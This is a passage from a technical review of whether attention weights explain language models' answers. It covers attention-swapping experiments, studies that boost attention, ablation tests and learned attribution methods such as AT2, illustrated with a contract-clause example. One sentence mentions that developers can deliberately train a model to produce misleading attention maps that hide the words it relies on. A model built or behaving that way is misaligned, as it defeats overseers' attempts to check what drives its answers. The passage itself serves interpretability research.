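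In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with images, using pictures in which people had marked the region that answers each question. In models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the picture, even when the model answered wrongly. The researchers suggest that associations learned from text can override what is in the image. One model mentioned a "nano receiver" after seeing the brand name Logitech, probably because the two often occur together in its training data.

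*Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between the two, in which software turns a long text into page images for the model to read. In all four models tested, attention to the evidence rose sharply in the middle and later layers, whether the answer was right or wrong. It was somewhat lower when the answer was wrong, most visibly in the two GLM models.

They then printed the labelled evidence in type one and a half times as large and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions from HotpotQA:

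| | Right with larger type | Wrong with larger type |
|---|---|---|
| Right with plain pages | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| Wrong with plain pages | 21.9% | 46.6% |

Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model often finds the evidence but fails to use it. Larger type could also help simply by making the words easier to read. A model that attends to the right line but misreads it would produce the same attention map. This problem doesn't arise with text input, because the model receives the exact tokens, so the *SelfElicit* results are a better guide for contracts in text form.

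*TRACE* (2026) reports a similar result for five audio models. Between 66.6% and 72.5% of their wrong answers still depended mainly on the right part of the recording, according to scores that estimate how much each part contributed.

### Finding without using

Studies that don't measure attention also find a gap between having the evidence and answering correctly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted essays between the text of a problem and the question about it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still recited the problem and the question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. The model recited and answered in separate runs, so it may have retrieved the text less well when answering.

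*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system that chooses which paragraphs to read before it answers. It had read every labelled paragraph in 1,510 of the 2,758 cases where its answer didn't match the reference. Some of those answers were probably correct but worded differently.

Attention to the evidence can still help predict whether an answer is right. The attention studies compare averages, and a high average for wrong answers can include some cases where the model missed the evidence completely. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, looks at individual answers and reports a correlation of 0.34 between attention to the correct option and answering correctly. Luo and colleagues found almost the same correlation, 0.35, for text after training a model's attention. In the quarter of *Mind's Eye* cases with the most attention to the correct option, the models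 were right only 35.7% of the time.

### When the answer is a copy

Attention predicts errors much better when the task is to copy something. In Wu and colleagues' needle-in-a-haystack tests, a model sometimes failed even with no heads masked. When it invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the text, the usual attention sink. When it repeated the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but attending to the wrong place.

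Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured the relationship in 126,473 trials with five small models. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu chose the eight heads in each model that attended most to this sentence in a short prompt. In longer prompts, he then measured their average share of attention on the sentence, $a^*$, from the last token before the answer. He compared this share with the model's loss, which measures how far the probability of the correct code fell:

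$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{short}}$ and $p_{\text{long}}$ are the probabilities of the correct code in the short and long prompts. The logarithm of $1/a^*$ explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained at most 8%.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the fitted line has a slope of 2.22. If the attention share falls from 0.6 to 0.3, log(1/$a^*$) rises by 0.69, and the line predicts that the loss will rise by 1.54. That would cut the probability of the correct code to about a fifth of its previous value. The actual relationship isn't linear, because the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply.

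These results are strong, but they depend on an unusual feature of the task. Most of the loss came from prompts where another sentence gave the river a different code and nothing indicated which code was right. There, attention largely tracked which of several equally good sentences the model copied. When no code conflicted, the attention share explained only 2–10% of the variation in loss, although there was also much less loss to explain.

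Liu measured attention and loss in the same run without changing the attention, so the results don't show that one caused the other. They do suggest that the studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. When the answer is a number to copy, the model has little left to do once a head attends to that number, but a HotpotQA question also requires it to combine the facts after finding them. Liu also used selected heads, while *SelfElicit* and *Seeing but Not Believing* averaged over all the heads in a layer, which may hide differences between right and wrong answers.

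### Attention to the wrong thing

More attention to a relevant passage can even accompany more errors. Nguyen and Salim used short text prompts to ask ten models about users' beliefs. All ten gave a false claim in the prompt more attention when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly.

In the written reasoning of many replies, the models checked whether the claim was true, although the question was only whether the user believed it. On false claims, the replies with such a check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over the ten models and four phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". The extra attention was therefore probably a sign that the models were answering a different question. Directly reducing that attention gave a clear improvement in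 only one model.

In other cases, attention follows the text that the model used by mistake. *MM-OPD* (2026) gives examples with charts and diagrams. In one, a model listed the three values it needed (22, 25 and 39), but then calculated with 22, 28 and 55 and reached the wrong conclusion. Its attention was stronger on the incorrect values it had used. That attention map would score badly against the labelled evidence, but it may accurately show how the model went wrong. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

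### Why a search tool may not explain the answer

A search engine only has to rank the right passage first. By that standard, an attention head has found clause 14.2 if the clause gets 3% of the head's attention and every other clause gets 1% or less. But most of the head's attention went elsewhere, and the model may have answered from its general knowledge of contracts.

The way QRHead selects heads adds to the problem, because it picks heads that agree with labels on the evidence and doesn't take the model's answer into account. A selected head might attend to the right clause but copy very little from it, because the value vectors there are short. Later layers might not use what it copied, or other heads might supply the same information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their heads are effective.

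Their results also show how far apart searching and answering can be. On CLIPPER, a set of claims to check against whole books, they gave each model the five chapters that its own heads had ranked highest:

| Model | Relevant chapters found | Accuracy on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2% | 74.1% |

The smallest model found nearly as many of the relevant chapters as the largest, but its accuracy was only a third as high. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model to find the passages and a larger one to write the answer. The small model's attention would then explain which text the larger model received, but not how the larger model used it.

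Masking the heads gives better evidence that they matter, because it changes the model's answers. But it removes everything a head contributes, from every part of the document, and the results are averages over many questions. To explain one reply about a notice period, a researcher would have to block the heads' attention to clause 14.2 alone and see whether the model still wrote "sixty".

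## Experiments that replace a model's attention weights

If an attention map explains a model's answer, changing the weights should change the answer. Suppose a model reads a contract and answers that either party may leave on sixty days' notice, and the map shows the most weight on clause 14.2. A researcher can keep the contract's text the same, move the weight from clause 14.2 to the payment terms, and run the calculation again. If the model still answers "sixty days", it didn't need that weight on clause 14.2 to reach its answer.

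Researchers began testing this in 2019, and their results started a dispute about whether attention weights explain anything at all. The models were much simpler than current language models. Most had a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information along as it goes, so that the vector at each word also holds information about its neighbours. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction:

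$$\hat y=\sigma\!\left(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ holds the final layer's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Each text has one set of attention weights, and only the final layer comes after them, so a researcher can easily substitute other weights and recompute the prediction.

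### Shuffled and invented weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested such models on film reviews, news topics, diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, and questions about news articles and short stories. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the effect of deleting the word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deletion. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, neither correlation was above 0.14. In simpler models with no recurrent network, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 for both tasks.

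They then shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one negative review, the model gave a large weight to "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time", and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by only 0.006. The prediction also changed little for many other texts, including some where one word had a very large weight.

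In their last test, Jain and Wallace searched for weights as different as possible from the model's own that gave nearly the same prediction:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}(\tilde y,\hat y)\le\varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two sets of weights, from 0 for identical sets to 0.69 for sets with nothing in common. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the prediction. With two possible answers, TVD is the change in the probability of either one. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

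For many texts, Jain and Wallace found replacement weights that differed from the original weights almost as much as possible but left the prediction nearly unchanged. In one film review, the new weights favoured "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction was still 0.01. A heat map of the new weights would highlight a different word as the reason for the same prediction, so they concluded that neither map should count as the explanation.

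Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these summaries are almost enough to determine the diagnosis, and moving attention weight away from those words changed the prediction considerably.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and deletion are imperfect standards of importance, that a prediction may have several good explanations, and that the model might never produce the weights they found.

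### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the largest weights mark the vectors that matter most to the final decision. They used models that sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the three sentences of a review had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the largest would leave 0.75 and 0.25.

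Removing the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, so the weights contained some information about which inputs mattered. But in models that gave one weight to each sentence, removing the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9–14% of texts. This low rate is partly unsurprising, since a review may express the same opinion in several sentences.

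Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. A better ranking of importance should change the decision after fewer removals. They compared the order of the attention weights with an order based on gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each weight would affect the decision. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the number of texts in which the gradient order changed the decision sooner was at least 1.6 times the number in which the attention order did. They often had to remove a large share of the weights before the decision changed, even in models that gave each of several hundred words its own weight.

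In models that didn't mix information between words, far fewer removals were enough, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for simple models and suggests that much of the problem comes from mixing before the attention layer.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that researchers can't freely swap a model's attention weights independently of the rest of the model. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, and each part adapts to the others. Jain and Wallace had made up new weights for one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

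They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. A typical film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to one number. Many sets of weights can give the same number, but the model still used one particular set.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked how much change a researcher should expect. They trained models that always gave every word the same weight. On the news and hockey-or-baseball tasks, the F1 scores of these models (out of 100) were within one point of those of models with ordinary attention. Shuffling the weights should have little effect when a model hardly needs attention, so they dropped these two tasks. They also trained eight copies of the ordinary model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between copies, which made the invented weights on that task less remarkable.

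For a fairer version of the original test, they trained whole models to imitate the ordinary model's predictions while using different attention weights, with a single set of learned parameters for all texts. The models succeeded on all four remaining tasks. Their attention weights diverged from the ordinary model's by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, and their F1 scores were about as high. These divergences were large, though smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found working one text at a time.

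Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They gave them to a simple model that looks at each word separately, with no information about its neighbours:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| From the ordinary model | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
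| From the imitating model | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The ordinary weights helped on every task. The imitating model's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. These results are good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on informative words, but weaker evidence about what the original model relied on. The simple model can only use a word's own meaning, while the recurrent network may have stored information about "waste" in the vector at "was".

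The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a reader can't infer from a map alone that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this doesn't make the weights arbitrary, and that swapping weights one text at a time exaggerates how freely they can vary. They granted that their own imitating models are a problem for anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction, but saw no problem for maps that are only meant to be plausible.

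Most of this evidence comes from classifying a single text, and results may differ for questions about a document. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling had a much larger effect in Jain and Wallace's test on news questions, where the model has to pick a name from the article. In the published examples for question answering, the invented weights moved to another mention of the correct answer. In a contract, the equivalent would be moving the weight from "sixty days" in clause 14.2 to "sixty days" in a summary of terms. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes work in which attention weights were essential for explaining models that compare two texts, but not models that classify one.

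### Why the swaps changed so little

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why many swaps had no effect. The final layer is linear, so its score for the whole text is the weighted average of the scores it would give each word's vector alone. If those scores are nearly equal, any set of weights gives nearly the same prediction.

An invented example with three words shows the difference. A score of 0 is neutral, and a negative score counts towards a negative review. In each of the last two columns, the named word has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each.

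| | Score of "film" | Score of "waste" | Score of "time" | Chance of positive, weight on "waste" | Chance of positive, weight on "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information mixed between words | −4.5 | −4.7 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information kept separate | 0 | −5.8 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the recurrent network has already spread the negative signal from "waste" to the other words. Moving the attention weight from "waste" to "film" therefore doesn't change the prediction, even if the prediction depends entirely on "waste" being in the text. This result shows that the model didn't need to read the information from the highlighted word's position, but the word itself may still have been important.

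Tutek and Šnajder tested this by training models to keep each word's vector close to what it was before the recurrent network processed it. On long film reviews, the F1 score fell only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1. But shuffling the attention weights lowered the score by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 in the ordinary model. The change in training made the weights matter much more, although Tutek and Šnajder warn that it doesn't make the maps foolproof.

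Even the ordinary model's loss of 13.4 points is substantial. Jain and Wallace reported the change for each text, and that change can be small for most texts even if the model gets a sizeable minority wrong.

Comparing this study with Wiegreffe and Pinter's also supports their claim that the parts of a model adapt to each other. Both studies used equal weights for every word, but Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model that way, while Tutek and Šnajder put the equal weights into a model that had already learned its own. The table shows how many F1 points each change cost:

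| Task | Equal weights from the start of training | Equal weights put in after training |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| News topics | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Long film reviews | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Anemia | 3.9 | 21.6 |

The two studies used slightly different models, so the exact gaps aren't reliable, but their direction is the same on all five tasks. A model can learn to do nearly as well without its own attention weights, but it depends on them once it has learned to use them.

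In preliminary tests, Tutek and Šnajder also added more recurrent layers. When the ordinary model had three layers, shuffling its attention weights lowered its score on long film reviews by only 1.4 points. If more layers mix information more thoroughly, an attention map from the last layer of a deep language model may have the same weakness.

### For or against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a passage made an answer more likely or less likely. Suppose someone asks whether the buyer in a contract may terminate in the first year, and the model's answer is no. One clause allows termination on notice, and another forbids it in the first year. Both clauses could have the same attention weight, even though the first made that answer less likely and the second made it more likely.

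Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. For each input, they took the part with the largest weight, $x^*$, removed or masked it, and calculated the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

The first term is the model's confidence with the full input, and the second is its confidence without $x^*$. If $\Delta C$ is negative, the part the model attended to most had been lowering its confidence in the answer. This happened in 31% of cases for restaurant and business reviews, 28% for news topics and 40% for questions about pictures.

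The model predicted a negative rating for one review that contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The attention weights marked both phrases as important but couldn't show that they affected the predicted rating in opposite ways. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the vectors doesn't solve this, because neither weights nor lengths can be negative.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives a score that can be positive or negative, and using this score reduced the error rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Part of that improvement comes from the test's design, because the score estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero, which is one of the three ways the researchers removed text. The error rates may not apply to models that write text, because the models tested were classifiers and systems for answering questions about pictures.

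*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a newer example from text generation, in which a language model was told not to say a particular word. In the hardest cases, the word in the instruction got 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it said the word anyway. The words "Do not" got 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so a few individual heads may have differed, but the averaged map would look almost the same whether or not the model obeyed.

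These problems are accidental, but developers can also deliberately train a model to produce a misleading map. Such a model puts little attention weight on the words it relies on and loses almost no accuracy.

### Raising attention to function words

The 2019 tests don't transfer directly to models that write text. Serrano and Smith noted that when a model chooses among thousands of possible next words, almost any change might alter its choice. Current models also have many attention layers, so changing the weights in one layer changes the vectors that all later layers receive. Two studies from 2026 instead increased attention to chosen tokens and checked whether the model did better.

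The experiment by Dangal and Shakya mentioned earlier, which raised attention to function words (articles and prepositions) and punctuation, tested whether these tokens work as relays. On this account, they collect information from nearby text and pass it on, so giving them more attention should help a model use earlier words. In every head and layer, the researchers added a constant to the scores of these tokens before the softmax:

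$$A'_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+B_j\right)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors, $B_j$ is the constant for function words and punctuation, and it is zero for all other tokens. They tried constants from 0.1 to 2.0. The table shows the largest significant changes, in percentage points, on the paper's measure of how much is lost with distance:

| Model | Runs | Result |
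|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant effect |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 2.8 points better at 15 tokens, 1.5 worse at 40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 5.0 points worse at 10 tokens |

The gains and losses in OPT nearly cancelled out over all distances.

The evidence doesn't fully support Dangal and Shakya's conclusion that the amount of attention these tokens receive matters little. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, the texts had at most 512 tokens, and two runs are too few to establish either harm or the absence of an effect. The paper defines loss with distance as a fall in attention, and its description of this experiment doesn't make clear that it scored the models' predictions instead.

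It is also uncertain how much attention moved. Adding a constant of 2.0 to a token's score multiplies its weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before the softmax normalizes the weights. If function words and punctuation had 40% of a head's attention, their share should roughly double, to about 83%. The measured increase was only 16–24%, and it may have been smaller at the longer distances that the researchers didn't check, where a relay would be most useful.

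Dangal and Shakya offer a second argument, from a test in which models had to recall one name among three similar ones. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. They say this contradicts what one would expect from the loss of attention with distance. But in their own measurements, OPT kept more of its attention at that distance than Llama did, so OPT's higher score is consistent with that expectation.

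In their most interesting positive result, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries did about a quarter as much damage to GPT-2's predictions at 80 tokens as inserting random words did. They suggest that a new comma helps because the model computes a new vector there, which can collect information from the preceding text. Extra attention to an existing comma adds no new vector.

### Raising attention to relevant tokens

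*DySCO* changes the scores in almost the same way but chooses the tokens differently. It addresses a problem that the researchers found in a route-finding task. The prompt lists connections between cities, each city has only one onward connection, and the model has to follow four of them. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. The model's retrieval heads still ranked the right line among the top 5% at most steps, but the share of attention on that line dropped sharply.

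*DySCO* tries to correct this each time the model writes a token:

1. It runs the model as far as the middle layers and averages the attention weights of the retrieval heads. To keep the scores steady, it blends them with those from the previous tokens.
2. It selects the highest-scoring tokens until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a maximum of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
3. It runs the full model with a constant added to the scores of the selected tokens in every head, and the model chooses its next token.

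The constant is the logarithm of 2 or 2.5, so it multiplies the selected tokens' weights by 2 or 2.5 before rescaling. If clause 14.2 had 2% of a head's attention and were the only text selected, a factor of 2.5 would raise its share to about 5%. With thousands of tokens selected, the increase would usually be smaller.

On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with the model writing out its reasoning, this raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points on MRCR, a test of finding one conversation among many similar ones. The model also gained 3.5 points on the CLIPPER claims about whole books and between 6 and 7 points on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents. The MRCR result is the least independent because the researchers used that test to choose their settings. The LongBench v2 results come from a subset of 264 questions, so a gain of a few points there is uncertain.

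The most useful results for understanding attention come from two weaker versions of the method. One used random heads to select the tokens. The other selected tokens once, at the start, and kept boosting the same ones. All the results are for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | LongBench v2 | Route finding, 16,000 tokens | Questions about novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.4% | 19% | 61% |
| Random heads | 47.0% | 20% | 63% |
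| Same tokens throughout | 47.5% | 23% | 64% |
| Full method | 51.2% | 33% | 66% |

On route finding, random heads gave almost no benefit and a fixed selection gave little. The model needs a different line at each step, so boosting the line for the first step doesn't help with the third. Random heads may have produced their smaller gains on the other tasks because many heads respond weakly to relevance.

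The method doesn't help on every task. It slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's score on LongBench v2 when the model answered without written reasoning, and it barely improved route finding at 32,000 tokens, where accuracy rose from 1% to 2%. It also makes generation about 1.7 times slower.

### Why both results can be true

Dangal and Shakya boosted every function word and punctuation mark, regardless of what the model was predicting, while *DySCO* boosts tokens that the retrieval heads select for the current step. Extra attention to a token can help only if its vector contains information useful for the prediction, and the vector at a typical "the" or "of" contains little that would help determine the next word. *DySCO*'s results with random heads are consistent with this, since a similar boost to the tokens those heads selected had almost no effect on route finding.

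The strength of the boost doesn't explain the difference. *DySCO* adds at most 0.92 to a score, while Dangal and Shakya added up to 2.0 and still found no consistent benefit.

The length of the input probably matters too. In a text of 512 tokens, the relevant words share the model's attention with few others and may already get enough. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, they may get so little that a modest increase changes the answer. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so their results alone don't show how much each difference contributed.

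*DySCO* shows that attention weights can affect what a language model writes, because the researchers changed the weights without changing the prompt or the model's learned parameters. This rules out the strongest reading of the 2019 results, that the weights make no difference. It doesn't show that a map of the unchanged weights explains the model's original answer. If increasing attention to clause 14.2 and several thousand other tokens changes "thirty days" to "sixty", the model had been giving the relevant text too little attention, but the experiment can't show which of those tokens made the difference or where "thirty" came from.

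## Experiments that remove text or block attention to it

Ablation directly tests whether clause 14.2 mattered by removing it and checking whether the model still writes "sixty days". If the probability of "sixty" falls sharply, the clause influenced the answer, whatever its attention weight was. Ablation can also test how well an attention map identifies the text that mattered.

### Three ways to take a clause away

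A researcher can delete the clause. This works with any model, including closed ones, but it also moves all the later text closer to the start of the document, and a later reference to "Section 14.2" no longer refers to anything.

With an open model, the researcher can leave clause 14.2 in place and block attention to it. The clause then has an attention weight of zero, and every other token keeps its position. If only the answer's tokens are blocked from attending to the clause, it can still affect the answer through the tokens of clause 15, which may have absorbed information from it in earlier layers. To remove the clause's influence completely, the researcher has to block attention to it from every later token, in every head and layer. Other text then gets more attention.

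The third option is to replace the clause with neutral text of the same length and style. The document then still reads naturally, and the surrounding text keeps its position. But any replacement may have an effect of its own. In *Reading Is Not Using*, a study of how models use financial filings, Liu and Liu (2026) therefore wrote five neutral versions of each passage and averaged the results.

### Two scores for a map

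Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of how well a map predicts the effects of removing text. Both are based on the probability of the answer the model gave, so they work for wrong answers too.

The top-*k* drop measures what happens when the *k* highest-scoring regions are missing:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X_{-k})$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $X$ is the full input and $X_{-k}$ is the input without those regions. Suppose a model gives "sixty days" a probability of 0.80 given the whole contract. One map ranks clause 14.2 first, and removing that clause lowers the probability to 0.20, so the top-1 drop is log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. Another map ranks the definitions first, and removing them lowers the probability only to 0.64, so its top-1 drop is 0.22. The larger drop shows that the first map was better for finding text that the answer depended on.

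The linear datamodeling score tests the whole map. The researcher removes regions at random, many times over, and records the probability of the answer each time. The map's prediction for each version is the sum of the scores of the regions that are left. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. For example, suppose a map gives the termination clause 0.6, the notices clause 0.3 and the definitions 0.1:

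| Regions left in | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Termination, notices | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Termination, definitions | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| Notices, definitions | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Definitions | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The predictions put the four versions in the right order except for the top two, which gives a score of 0.8.

The top-*k* drop usually leaves most of the document intact. For the linear datamodeling score, however, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed each region with probability one half, so the model typically had only half of the text.

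### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ablation to build better maps. Their method, AT2 (short for "Attribution with Attention"), learns how much each head's attention says about the effect of removing text. A region's score is

$$\hat s(R)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,s_{\ell h}(R)$$

where $s_{\ell h}(R)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives the region, averaged over the answer's tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient learned for that head. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means 1,024 coefficients.

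Suppose one head gives 0.40 of its attention to the termination clause and 0.10 to a header, while another gives 0.05 to the clause and 0.60 to the header. A plain average ranks the header first, with 0.35 to the clause's 0.225. If the first head is weighted by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, the clause ranks first, with 0.365 to the header's 0.15.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples for each model and ran 32 random ablations on each example, or 64,000 runs per model. In each run, they hid about half the tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer and head. They started with equal coefficients and adjusted them to maximize the correlation between the predicted and actual effects. The coefficients then stay fixed, so mapping a new document requires no ablations.

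The AT2 experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three sets of questions, taking 400 examples from each dataset. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning, the regions included parts of that reasoning as well as the text it was given.

AT2 beat plain averaging and a gradient method on the two measures. It did about as well as a method that fits new scores for every example, which needs at least 32 ablations per example to match AT2. AT2 also worked well on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly. Phi's largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while Llama's were spread more evenly. That may partly explain why averaging over all layers was worse for Phi, although the researchers didn't test this.

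In one example, Phi-3.5-mini wrote that a football kicker had scored field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the match report. The plain average of attention across heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token, while AT2's scores closely matched those from 256 ablations.

The coefficients worked about as well when trained on a general set of instructions as when trained on the task itself, and those learned from single tokens also worked for sentences. Models answered HotpotQA questions better when asked again with only the passages that AT2 scored highest.

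Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied much the same method to regions of images, again with 2,000 training examples and 32 ablations each. Their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task, show how large the improvement can be:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
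| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

A drop of 1.00 reduces the probability of the model's text to about 37% of its earlier value, and a drop of 0.29 reduces it to about 75%. On images of documents, the learned coefficients scored 0.74 and 1.09, while average attention scored 0.42 and 0.33.

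Random scores reached 0.31 on the first measure, probably because random positive numbers add up to more when more regions are left in, and the model's text also becomes more probable. Average attention scored 0.40, only a little better than chance.

Both studies trained the coefficients on random ablations and then tested them by ablation, which gives this method an advantage over the others. The results are good evidence that attention weights contain information about which text matters. They don't show that a head with a large coefficient supplied the answer, since it may only attend to the same clause as a different head that supplied it.

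Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits. First, a sum of separate scores can't represent interactions, such as a clause that matters only if the definitions are also present. Second, a model attends to text relevant to several possible next words. If "sixty" and "ninety" were both likely, the map may highlight passages that support either one, even though the model wrote only "sixty".

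### Cases where the source is known

Researchers can also judge a map by creating a case where they already know which text the model used. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) gave models passages that contradict what the models had learned in training. One passage says that Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" almost certainly took the answer from the passage, while one that answers "Newport" relied on its memory.

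The study used five models, GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters. It compared four ways of highlighting the important tokens:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures the effect on the answer's score.
- Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- The attention method uses a single head from the last layer.
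- MechLight also uses the attention of a single head, but it chooses whichever head in any layer did most to favour the model's answer over the competing one.

The table shows results for a single contradictory passage. The first column of numbers shows how much the five highest scores reduce uncertainty about whether the model used the passage or its memory, as a share of the total uncertainty. The second is based on the rank of the answer token, where 1 means it always came first and 0.33 corresponds to third place.

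| Method | Uncertainty removed | Score for finding the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | 0.147 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |

None of the methods is very informative about the source. The two methods that use attention get different results mainly because they use different heads, so the poor result for the last layer doesn't apply to all attention maps. But MechLight requires the two competing answers in advance, and it chooses a different head depending on which of them the model gave. Some of its success in revealing the source may therefore come from how it chooses the head.

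Sun and colleagues found position biases when a text contained two contradictory passages. In the longer texts, the two attention methods tended to favour the first passage even when the answer came from the second. Feature ablation and integrated gradients had the opposite bias, and swapping the passages removed neither. Ablating one token at a time is therefore not a neutral standard for judging whether an attention map is biased by position. All four methods also became less accurate with longer passages, though even the longest were far shorter than a typical contract.

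### Outdated facts and missing steps

In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) had even more control over what information the models needed. He trained small models (10.7 million parameters) to look up values in a list of 32 records, then blocked attention to individual records to see which ones the answer depended on.

When only one record matched the question, the ablation results were consistent with the attention maps. The record with the most attention was the right one in 99% of the examples the models solved. Hiding it changed the answer 98% of the time, and hiding a random other record never did.

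They disagreed when the list contained several values for the same item and only the last was current. Allchin took the smallest group of records that accounted for 90% of the attention. In all five models he trained, this group included an outdated record in every example. It contained 13 to 15 of the 32 records on average, although the answer usually depended on only one or two. In a contract with an amended notice period, the map might likewise highlight both the old and new periods, even if later layers correctly ignored the old one.

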